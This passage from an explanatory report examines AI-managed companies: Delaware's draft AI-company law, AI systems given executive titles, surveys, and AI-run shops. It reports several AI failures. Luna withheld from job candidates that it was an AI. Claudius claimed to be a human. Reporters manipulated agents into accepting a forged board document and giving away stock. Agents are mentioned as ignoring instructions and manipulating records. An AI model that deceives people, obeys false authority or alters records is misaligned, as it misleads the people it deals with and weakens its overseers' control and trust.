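So far the client is probably $4 million short. But section 81-402 requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. After the judgment, the AIC needs more than $5.5 million in assets to cover the $5 million it owes and the $500,000 minimum. It has $1 million, so the firm would owe it just over $4.5 million. That is enough to pay the client in full, so the shield would not have protected the firm at all.

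Under Section 81-303, however, a member isn't liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the aim was for owners not to be automatically liable, as in any limited liability company. This suggests that the drafters did not intend an unlimited duty to top up.

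Now suppose the logistics firm owns an ordinary LLC whose human manager wipes the records. The LLC pays its $1 million, and the firm normally owes nothing more unless a court pierces the corporate veil, which courts seldom do. Delaware sets no general minimum capital for LLCs and doesn't require their owners to add more. But the client may be able to sue the manager for her own negligence, and the LLC may have a mismanagement claim against her that could benefit its creditors.

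| | AIC, if the shield holds | AIC, if a creditor can enforce the top-up | LLC with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Owner pays the client | Nothing | $4 million, through the AIC | Normally nothing |
| Manager pays | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever she owes and can afford |
| Client's loss | $4 million | Nothing | Up to $4 million |

Few managers could pay $4 million, so the client might do as badly with the AIC as with the LLC. The logistics firm would owe the full $5 million if it ran the agent inside its own business. It can already avoid that by putting the agent in a thinly funded LLC. The draft law makes the owner's position more secure by removing the instrument and agency arguments, but it also imposes a capital requirement that doesn't apply to LLCs.

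The AIC must also indemnify its member for amounts incurred in lawsuits over its role as member, unless the claim arises from certain breaches of duty. If the client sued both the firm and the AIC, the AIC might have to pay the firm's legal bills from the same $1 million, leaving even less for the client.

### The case for the AIC

Patibanda-Sanchez announced the proposal in July 2026 with John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, which encodes law and regulation into AI systems. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that software will trade on its own whether or not the law provides for it, so a ban would probably fail. They expect such businesses to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach if the United States provides no legal form for them. A registered company, they write, gives the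 law "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the commission's subcommittee, said in June that Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents use its stock trading platforms, and that no party is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong. His example doesn't support the claim about accountability very well, because a customer who lost money through an agent that Morgan Stanley had deployed could sue the bank, which is one of the largest in the world.

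Working out whom to sue is harder when many agents from different suppliers work together. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model, while a group of cheap open-source agents probes her router and looks for nearby access points. If a neighbour's network went down, it could be difficult to tell which system was responsible. An AIC would solve this problem for its own agent, because the company would be liable whichever copy acted. It would not help with agents that had no identifiable owner.

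*How to Count AIs* also predicts that AI entities that act coherently will respond rationally to liability. An agent whose goal is to make money for its company might well avoid lawsuits that would empty the company's account. But the agent loses nothing of its own, and if it had a different goal, it might treat the company's capital as expendable. The member has money at risk, so liability may work mainly by giving the member a reason to choose a careful agent.

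The argument about offshore business also has a weakness, because American courts could probably already reach a company that registers, puts up capital and submits its records to the state. Someone who wants to run an agent anonymously has little reason to apply. The proposal would work best for operators between these two groups, who would accept supervision in return for limited liability and a recognised name for signing contracts. Nobody seems to know how many there are, and Spotlight Delaware found it unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the scheme.

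Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, argues more modestly that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this" because so many American businesses incorporate there (WHYY, *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*). That is a good reason to study AI-managed companies, and perhaps run a small trial, but it doesn't show that the trial needs a liability shield.

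### Companies without human controllers in existing law

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued more than a decade ago that American law already allowed a company with no human in control. His method relies on LLC law, which lets founders write their own operating agreement. A founder forms an LLC, signs an agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws as its only member. If the LLC survives, the program effectively controls a legal entity that can own property and make contracts, with no owner to overrule it.

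The last step is the weak point because many LLC statutes, including Delaware's, dissolve a company that has no members unless someone acts, often within 90 days. A possible workaround is to form two LLCs and make each the sole member of the other, so that both have a member but no human is a member of either. In 2017 Bayern and five co-authors examined company law in the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and found several ways to place autonomous software within some kind of legal structure.

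In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay and Daniel Gervais similarly argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company without a human in charge. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez said that agentic AI probably couldn't be used to start an LLC, because the process has various "human touches" built in. The two views are compatible, since in Bayern's scheme a person starts the LLC and leaves afterwards.

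A lawyer could also try a less extreme version. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a plan for an AI-run LLC that would produce inventions and creative works. The clinic acknowledged that the company might not be viable because of differences between jurisdictions. It is even less certain whether courts would accept Bayern's full scheme. A judge who disliked the result could find that two companies owning each other have no real member, or appoint a receiver to take charge.

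Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, replied to Bayern in a 2018 article, *Algorithmic Entities*. LoPucki accepted that the scheme could work and argued that algorithms could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, but objected to the consequences. Because prison doesn't deter an algorithm, LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to have their greatest advantage over ordinary ones in crime and terrorism. Owning a company would also give an algorithm a legal identity, which it could use to trade and accumulate wealth without revealing what it was. American states rarely know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones had no human controller.

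Delaware's draft meets some of these objections. The company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase, and its public filing must state that an AI agent manages it. The company dissolves if it has no member. One AIC can't be the member of another, which blocks the simplest form of circular ownership. The text doesn't rule out a longer circle, in which each AIC owns an LLC that is the member of the other AIC. The committee could refuse to admit such a structure during the trial, but Delaware would need to close the gap if it later made AICs permanent.

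None of this affects people who want to conceal that an AI controls their company, because they can still use an ordinary LLC. If Bayern is right, a state that wants a human in control of every company would have to change its ordinary company law, not just reject the AIC.

### The critics and the replies

In a Bloomberg Law article, David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and warned of "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that Delaware was trying "to define where exactly liability lands". The draft defines the AIC's own liability but not yet the member's, because the shield conflicts with the duty to top up. In a serious case, most of the money would have to come from the member.

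Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, a scholar of corporate law, questioned whether the AIC would give owners the protection they expect. Jenkins also asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, has the opposite worry to Lipton's. In TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, he predicts "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason behind it. The worked example shows how either could be right, because the shield is generous if section 81-303 prevails and close to worthless if a creditor can enforce the top-up. The drafters could settle the matter by capping the top-up at a stated sum.

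Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the state has "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from AI-governed companies. He hopes officials will keep hazardous businesses out of the sandbox but sees little in the proposal to guarantee it. Fasken lists remedies that other critics have raised, such as compulsory insurance, a guarantee from the parent company and higher minimum capital for riskier work. Insurance looks the most useful. If the AIC in the example had carried a $5 million policy that covered the loss, the client would have been paid however the court read the draft, and the insurer would have had a reason to inspect the agent beforehand.

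Fasken also reports doubts about the activity logs, after recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and manipulated records. Under the draft, the agent creates the main record of its own actions. A dishonest human manager can falsify the books too, but her colleagues, bank and auditor usually keep their own records. The draft lets the state demand records, but it doesn't require anyone independent of the agent to make them. An obvious amendment would be to require separate logging by a system that the agent can't alter.

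Other critics, like supporters of Ohio's bill, want a person who can be punished, so payments by the AIC don't fully meet their concern. The draft partly addresses this by making the member liable for wilful violations of law, which it defines to include violations the member should have known about. But the member will itself be a company during the trial period, and the draft doesn't require any individual in that company to oversee the agent.

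In October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents. In his letter, quoted in WHYY's *Del. idea for AI-run companies draws eye of powerful congressional committee*, he expressed concern that the AIC could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts and that the plan would lock out competitors. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

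The way Delaware developed the plan gives some support to these suspicions. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay set out the proposal together. She would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital, while his company leads the partnership developing the framework and could presumably sell compliance software to applicants. Her department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements they had. Asked about its role, Zeberkiewicz's firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, replied that practising lawyers have always helped write Delaware's company statutes and that the legislature makes the decisions. This is true, but those lawyers' clients are often the businesses the statutes protect.

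Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, raised a more general objection in an August 2025 essay, before the draft existed. He argued that developers should build AI for people, not to be a person, and he feared that people would come to believe AI systems were conscious and campaign for their rights. Under the draft, the company, not the agent, holds property and can sue. But the draft extends the word "person" to cover an AI agent in its role as manager, and in an earlier article carried by Technical.ly, Gervais and Nay described AI systems as "a new type of artificial person". A drafter who wanted to avoid Suleyman's concern could delete the extended definition and instead list the provisions that apply to the agent.

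### Competition between states

Delaware has a large financial interest in company law. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees from the more than 2 million companies registered there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. According to Fasken, 68% of the Fortune 500 were incorporated in Delaware in 2022. Texas and Nevada have since been trying to attract these companies with laws that favour managers, and several prominent ones have moved. *Proposed Changes to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2025) links these departures with an earlier set of amendments to Delaware's corporation statute.

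Officials have been open about the commercial motive. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". State senator Stephanie Hansen said in Delaware News, the state's news service, that the sandbox would put Delaware "ahead of other states". In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban urged any governor who wanted more revenue to let people incorporate with an AI agent, because the first state to do so would make a lot of money. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project.

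The trial would raise little money by itself. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so Delaware would need 20,000 of them to add 1% to the $2 billion. Delaware would gain more by becoming the usual home of AI-managed companies in general. That gives the state a reason to offer owners attractive terms, while most of the people these companies might injure live elsewhere and have no vote in Delaware.

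LoPucki thought this kind of competition, combined with the ease of moving a company between states, would make it virtually impossible for any single government to stop algorithms from controlling companies. If Ohio bans AI managers and Delaware allows them, a founder in Cleveland can form an AIC in Delaware through a subsidiary there. Delaware law would normally determine who may manage the AIC, even in an Ohio court. The draft tries to extend Delaware law to the member's liability and, where the usual rules on conflicts between states' laws permit, to claims for injuries.

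A ban in one state could still restrict AICs there. Ohio controls its own licences and public contracts, and it could apply its safety rules to anyone who operates in the state. It might also refuse to register AICs for local business, although the Constitution limits how far a state can obstruct interstate trade. These measures would regulate what an AIC does in Ohio, but an AI could still manage it. Only Congress could set one rule for Delaware, Texas and Nevada. TechRadar reports that Comer has warned of federal legislation if Delaware's safety assessments don't satisfy him.

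## AI systems given executive and board titles

Companies gave AI systems senior titles years before Delaware drafted a law for AI managers. The best-known cases are an investment tool in Hong Kong, a chief executive at a Chinese games company, a robot at a rum brand and a board member at Kazakhstan's state fund. There is no public evidence that any of them made a decision that people in the organisation couldn't overrule.

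### VITAL, Tang Yu and Mika

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. The firm invested in biotechnology, where many investments fail, and wanted VITAL to identify the companies most likely to fail. VITAL assessed risk on 50 parameters using fuzzy logic, a method that lets a statement such as "this company is risky" be partly true. An analyst at Aging Analytics, the British company that made VITAL, said it wasn't a machine-learning system because biotech companies don't disclose enough data to train one.

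Directors in Hong Kong normally have to be natural persons, although some private companies may have another company as a director. VITAL was neither a person nor a company. When it was appointed, Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, objected that board members have to talk to each other, which VITAL couldn't do. In 2017 the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said that VITAL was an observer without a vote, so the human members made every decision. They used its analysis when they invested in Insilico Medicine, which uses computers to look for drugs, but nobody knows whether they would have invested without it. The firm had stopped using VITAL by 2019.

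NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, made a system called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary in August 2022. Mint reports that Tang Yu's job is to streamline processes, improve the quality of work and supply data for decisions, and that it also handles approvals. Approving things is closer to directing work than anything VITAL did. But Tang Yu's authority depends heavily on whether it approves acquisitions or holiday requests, and on how often a person reverses its decisions, and the public claims about it don't include either detail. The parent company's human board could presumably overrule Tang Yu or take away its title.

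Mika is a humanoid robot that Hanson Robotics built for Dictador, a rum brand with ties to Colombia and Poland. Dictador calls it a chief executive. Its duties are to find potential clients by analysing data, select artists to design bottles and manage projects. Human executives reportedly kept the major decisions. Dictador wanted Mika to attract publicity and present the company as committed to technology. Mint describes the results as mixed. Mika attracted a lot of publicity, but Dictador's revenue grew more slowly than the industry average, and the robot kept pausing before its answers in an interview with Fox.

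### SKAI's seat at Samruk-Kazyna

SKAI has the strongest claim of any AI system to formal authority. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, added the system to its board in October 2025 as an independent voting member. The fund said this would reduce the influence of the human factor and make its governance more transparent. It also notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange of the appointment.

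By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), which reports a briefing by Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation. Each meeting covered three to seven items, so SKAI considered between 18 and 42. It produced an opinion on each item and voted accordingly. Ospanov said that SKAI, like the other members, voted for almost everything.

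The vote probably doesn't count in law. QAMS, Kazakhstan's association of minority shareholders, asked the country's financial regulator about the appointment and published the answer. The regulator said that under Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies only a natural person can be a director, and that this rule is mandatory for all such companies, including state-owned ones. It added that an independent director has to exercise professional judgement and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility, as TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports. This is a regulator's reading and not a court judgment, but Article 54(1) leaves little room for a different reading.

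SKAI's independence is also doubtful because Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model and the government owns the fund. The system runs on the fund's own servers, under the control of the managers whom an independent director is supposed to supervise. A person who worked for the ministry and depended on those managers for information would not normally qualify as an independent director.

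Discounting SKAI's votes would rarely have changed a result, because the other members voted the same way. The unanimity also makes SKAI's influence hard to measure. The votes would look the same whether the human members followed SKAI's opinions or SKAI endorsed whatever the managers' papers recommended. The fund could find out by asking the human members to record their views before they read SKAI's opinion and counting how often they changed their minds.

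The same fund is introducing AI assistants for procurement, finance, investment, personnel and other areas. Its chairman told the government that within two years AI would take part in 70% of management decisions, according to Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ*. The assistants have no board seat, but they could easily affect more decisions than SKAI's vote does. The fund also forecasts that 62 AI projects will be worth more than $1.3 billion to it over five years. Most of them are in industrial production, such as managing pressure in oil reservoirs, so the forecast isn't evidence about SKAI.

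Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that Kazakhstan is moving to overhaul its state fund after a corruption scandal. The scandal doesn't show that SKAI failed to improve transparency unless the conduct came before the board while SKAI was on it.

### Share prices and savings

Mint reports that NetDragon's share price rose 10% in the six months after Tang Yu's appointment and outperformed the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index. It also reports that operational delays fell by 15% and operating expenses by 15.6%. Mint gives no source for these figures, so they are best treated as the company's own claims.

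Even if the share price figure is right, it doesn't show that Tang Yu had any effect, because nobody knows what the shares would have done under a human chief executive. In the same six months China lifted most of its Covid restrictions and approved more new games, and either could have raised the price. Shares also move a lot by chance. If the standard deviation of a company's yearly share return is 40%, which is not unusual, then over six months it is about 28% (40% × √0.5). The shares would rise by 10% or more in about a third of all half-years with no change in management.

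Comparing NetDragon's shares with the Hang Seng accounts for movements in the whole market, but not for changes in the games industry or in NetDragon's other business. Economists usually compare a company's shares with those of similar companies over the day or two around an announcement. But a rise in that period would only show that investors liked the news, and they may have liked the publicity more than the management.

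NetDragon's revenue fell by 27.9% in the first half of 2025, which Mint attributes to difficult market conditions. Crediting Tang Yu with the rise in the share price would also mean blaming it for the fall in revenue. The savings can't be clearly attributed to Tang Yu either, because companies with human chief executives also cut costs.

### A human face on machine decisions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the opposite arrangement, in which an AI would run the company and he might stay on as its public face. On a podcast in November 2025 he said it would be to his shame "if OpenAI is not the first big company run by an AI CEO". He thought the obstacle would be that workers might not accept an AI chief executive with the power to hire and fire. Mark Zuckerberg has said that he is training an AI agent to do part of his job at Meta. This would be assistive use if the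 agent found information for him, as when Satya Nadella uses GPT-5 to prepare for meetings at Microsoft, but the agent would be directing work if it decided which teams got more money.

Nick Butler and Sverre Spoelstra, who study organisations at Stockholm and Lund universities, criticise Altman's idea in The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?* and call it a reversal of the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that seemed to play chess but had a human player hidden inside. In Altman's company, the public would see a person while hidden software made the decisions. Butler and Spoelstra think Tang Yu and Mika are probably publicity stunts, which would make them closer to the original Turk, with a machine on show and people doing the work.

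They also argue that an AI system can't truly lead because it can imitate concern for employees but not feel it. This is less convincing as a general objection, because an employee who wants a fair decision about her redundancy may not care whether the decision-maker feels anything. Their complaint about the human face is stronger, because it would hold even if the AI system made every decision well. An employee who took her case to Altman would be arguing with someone who hadn't made the decision and perhaps couldn't explain it.

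Altman has discussed the idea openly, so it would not be a complete deception. But an employee can't learn from a podcast remark who decided her case. The company could fix this by stating whether a person made each important decision and what the system had recommended.

Altman's arrangement would comply with natural-person rules and with Ohio's bill, even though an AI system would run the company. SKAI's appointment breaks Kazakhstan's rule, but its vote has probably changed very little. A title therefore shows little about who directs the work, whether a human or an AI system holds it.

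Brunswick Review's *Will AI CEOs Replace Humans?* argues that a company really led by AI wouldn't need an AI chief executive, because many connected systems would manage it together. A ban on AI officers would have no effect on such a company, even though people might direct almost none of its work.

### The legitimacy argument

Altman's reason for staying on could also support reserving the post for humans. Employees, customers and shareholders may accept authority only from a person. If so, a company led by an AI system would have trouble getting people to cooperate, however good the system's decisions were. This argument is separate from accountability, because staff might refuse to take orders from an AI chief executive even if it had enough insurance to compensate everyone it harmed.

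One version of the argument is a prediction about how people will behave, which evidence can test. Another is the moral claim that people are entitled to take orders only from someone who could be in their position, and who can lose a job or feel ashamed. Surveys can't settle the moral claim, because people might willingly obey a machine and still be wronged by it.

The Kazakh government owns all of Samruk-Kazyna, but private investors hold shares in several of its companies. QAMS, which represents minority shareholders, concluded that SKAI's appointment created serious risks and would reduce investors' trust. It also asked the prosecutor general to assess whether the appointment was legal. These are one association's objections, and they don't show that investors sold any shares.

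### What surveys have found

The survey closest to the question comes from Watch Chest, a luxury watch retailer, which asked 2,180 American adults whether AI should replace top executives such as chief executives and chief financial officers. Most said no. Watch Chest collected the answers through SurveyMonkey and weighted them to match the census. The results by group, mostly from Security Today's *Americans Oppose Replacing Corporate Leaders With AI* (2026), vary widely:

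| Respondents | Share in favour of AI executives |
|---|---|
| Sex | Women 25.2%; men 45.5% |
| Age | 18–29: 20.9%; 30–44: 38%; 45–60: 41.8%; 61 and over: 16.8% |
| Income | Under $50,000: 16.4%; $150,000–$199,999: 54.6% |
| Region | Midwest 18.1%; South 29.8%; Northeast 37.9%; West 42.5% |

The results for men and women imply that about 35% of all respondents were in favour, while the results by age imply about 29%, if each age group is weighted by its rough share of the adult population. These totals should agree, but they differ by well over the stated margin of error of 2.1 percentage points. That margin also applies only to the whole sample. If a tenth of the respondents earned between $150,000 and $199,999, the margin for that group would be more than six points, so its apparent majority in favour may not be real.

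Still, opposition is large enough that these problems probably don't change the overall result. The implications for legitimacy are less certain. Watch Chest asked whether AI should replace executives, and someone can answer no and still buy from a company that does it. About a third were in favour, which is also a lot if, as the strict version of the argument holds, nobody would accept a machine in the post.

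Express Employment Professionals' *Canadian Companies and Employees Still Prefer the Human Touch Over AI* (June 2026) reports a Canadian survey that the Harris Poll conducted for the staffing company in November 2025. Of the 504 respondents who make hiring decisions, 76% wanted to keep people involved in managing crises, 75% in handling grievances, 72% in decisions about ethics and compliance, and 70% in choosing whom to lay off. The figures for the 502 job seekers were slightly lower, at 74%, 70%, 68% and 67%, in that order.

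The survey didn't ask about AI chief executives, and keeping people "involved" is a weak requirement, since a manager who reads out a list of redundancies drawn up by software would meet it. The staffing company also makes money by placing human workers. Some respondents may have been thinking more about their own jobs than about who should have authority. Canadian HR Reporter's *Canadians prefer human judgment over AI for high-stakes HR decisions* reports that 75% of job seekers whose companies use AI feared it would reduce the workforce.

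In a survey of more than 500 chief executives for Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, 94% said an AI agent could advise on business decisions at least as well as a human board member, according to Fortune (2025). The survey also found that 89% thought AI could produce a better strategic plan than a member of their executive team. The executives were judging other people's jobs, and being able to give good advice is different from having the right to decide.

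In 2023 the education company edX surveyed more than 1,500 executives and knowledge workers, and nearly half of the chief executives said AI could replace most or all of their role, as Fortune (2023) reported. AI systems have changed so much since then that the figure is mainly of historical interest. The chief executives were also judging what AI could do, not whom employees would follow.

Brunswick Review mentions surveys in which almost two-thirds of workers worldwide said they would trust a "robot boss" more than a human one. It doesn't name the surveys, but the figure resembles a result that Oracle published in 2019, before the current generation of AI. Brunswick Review suggests that these workers want a consistent manager and would still need a person to inspire them. Or perhaps they were thinking of a bad manager they knew, while Watch Chest's respondents were thinking of executives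 they had never met.

### Experience, choice and the need for a law

One reply to the legitimacy argument is that people will get used to AI leaders. In KPMG's *Canadian business leaders expect agentic AI to reshape the workforce* (2026), 39% of 306 executives expected AI agents to lead project management for teams within two to three years. A worker who has taken instructions from such an agent for a few years might find an AI chief executive less strange.

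EY (2026) found that Canadians who use AI are much more open to letting it make decisions than those who don't, and concluded that exposure drives acceptance. The comparison can't establish that, because people who already like the idea are more likely to start using AI. Respondents were also most comfortable with small decisions that are easy to reverse, such as redeeming loyalty points, whereas executives make large decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing a factory. Even when AI systems perform accurately, 72% of respondents said human oversight was essential.

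Other results suggest that familiarity may not be enough. HRD's *Trust gap widens* reports that a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults found people using AI more but trusting it less. In Watch Chest's survey, adults under 30 were about half as likely to support AI executives as those aged 45 to 60, so support may not grow with the next generation either. None of these surveys followed the same employees before and after they started working under an AI manager, which would be a good test.

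The other reply is that people do prefer human leaders but don't need a law to get them. If customers avoid companies led by AI and good employees refuse to work there, those companies will lose money and owners will have a reason to appoint people. Sandle (2026) warns in *Who should lead in the age of AI?* that the damage to a company's reputation from replacing executives entirely could outweigh the savings. Some people might pay extra for human leadership simply because it is human, as they do for handmade goods. A ban would impose the majority's preference on the roughly one third of Americans who apparently don't object to AI leaders, and on owners willing to take the risk.

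This reply works best for people who can leave. A shareholder in a listed company can sell her shares, and most customers can shop elsewhere. An employee in a town with one large employer has much less choice, and so does a tenant whose landlord sells the building to a company run by AI. Competition could also work against them if AI leadership were so much cheaper that companies with human leaders couldn't survive.

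People also need to know who is in charge before they can choose whether to buy from a company or work for it. A company with a human figurehead and an AI system making the decisions could attract customers and staff who would have avoided it had they known. Requiring companies to disclose which important decisions an AI system makes in practice would help these people more than reserving titles for humans, although often only the company could check whether the disclosure was true.

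## Shops and simulated companies managed by AI agents

Some people want to reserve senior posts for humans because they think AI systems can't do the work. That claim is easier to test than claims about accountability or legitimacy, because anyone with some money can put an AI agent in charge of a business and see how it does. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, has done so with vending machines, a café and a shop. Researchers have also put agents in charge of simulated companies.

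### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's model Claude and "effectively acts as the chief executive officer of the operation", according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

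*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Luna found decorators through Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. It monitors the shop through security cameras and messages the staff on Slack.

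Luna also advertised for staff and interviewed candidates. It didn't always tell them that it was an AI. When one pointed out that Luna's camera was off, it replied that it had no face. At first it hired two clerks, who earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

Andon Labs remains the clerks' legal employer and guarantees their pay, even when Luna cancels a shift. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's launch post as saying that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." Andon Labs also chooses which model Luna runs on, and has changed it twice in eight months. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was using Opus 4.8 by August. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen.

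Luna made some elementary mistakes. SFist (2026) reports that it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. Later errors in the rota closed the shop for several days. Luna kept ordering candles, and the 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers it bought for the staff bathroom ended up on sale in the shop. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) recounts that the AI manager of Andon Labs' café there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

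In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. According to TechFeed, it recorded only six of the 17 and let the rest pass, although on one occasion the clerk was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna had lost track of the handbook, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the clerk was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

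Luna failed here by being too lenient, and Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. A post published in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says that any failure of the shop would be Luna's own and not that of "a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain", but at least in this case, the engineers had to intervene.

### How much money the shop has lost

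Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), citing TIME, reports that the balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. An SFGate reporter who visited in September wrote that sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

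The real loss is probably larger. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. Two full-time clerks on $23 an hour would cost about $8,000 a month, or $36,000 from the opening in April to the middle of August. Rent and wages would come to more than $70,000, but the balance fell by less than $39,000. If sales didn't even cover the cost of the AI, Andon Labs must have paid some of these bills from another account.

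Luna estimated that the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even. That is about $15,000 a month, which would roughly cover the rent and two full-time wages but not stock. If the $500 referred to sales, the estimate was too low.

These losses don't show that a person would have done better. Gift shops on expensive streets often lose money in their first year, and nobody opened a second shop with the same rent and budget but a human manager. The founders never expected the business to be lucrative. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs. As marketing, it has probably been worth the money.

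It's also unclear how much Luna manages. Felix Carson, one of the clerks, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check things in the back room because that would leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager", mainly because it is flexible about time off. Another employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had. Lee and colleagues classed software as a manager if workers had to justify departing from its output, and Luna barely meets that test. Its title overstates its authority, which it partly shares with the clerks and Andon Labs.

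### Project Vend

Andon Labs had already worked with Anthropic on a smaller business. In the spring of 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought heavy tungsten cubes that employees had requested as a joke, then sold them at a loss. It gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts but brought them back within days.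 For about a day it claimed to be a person who would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver products. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but also that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and models could fix many of the faults.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), tested that prediction. The shop got newer models, better records of costs and customers, and a separate agent for custom merchandise. Anthropic also put an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash above Claudius to set targets and approve financial decisions. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

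Seymour Cash probably deserves little of the credit for the shop's improvement. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of the sale. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thought the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive. Because the models and tools also changed, the figures can't show how much any one change helped, but Anthropic thought one of the most useful was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

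Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says this is why Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal improves on an agent's proposal only when she knows something about the projects herself. Seymour rarely knew anything that Claudius didn't, so its approval added little independent judgement. When an engineer proposed locking in a price for onions to be delivered in January, both agents were enthusiastic. A staff member then told them about a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures.

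The agents were also bad at recognising who had authority over them. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a man named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that when Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. They also forged a board document suspending Seymour's powers, and Seymour accepted it. A chief executive that obeys false claims of authority is dangerous, even if it sets prices well.

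### Simulated companies

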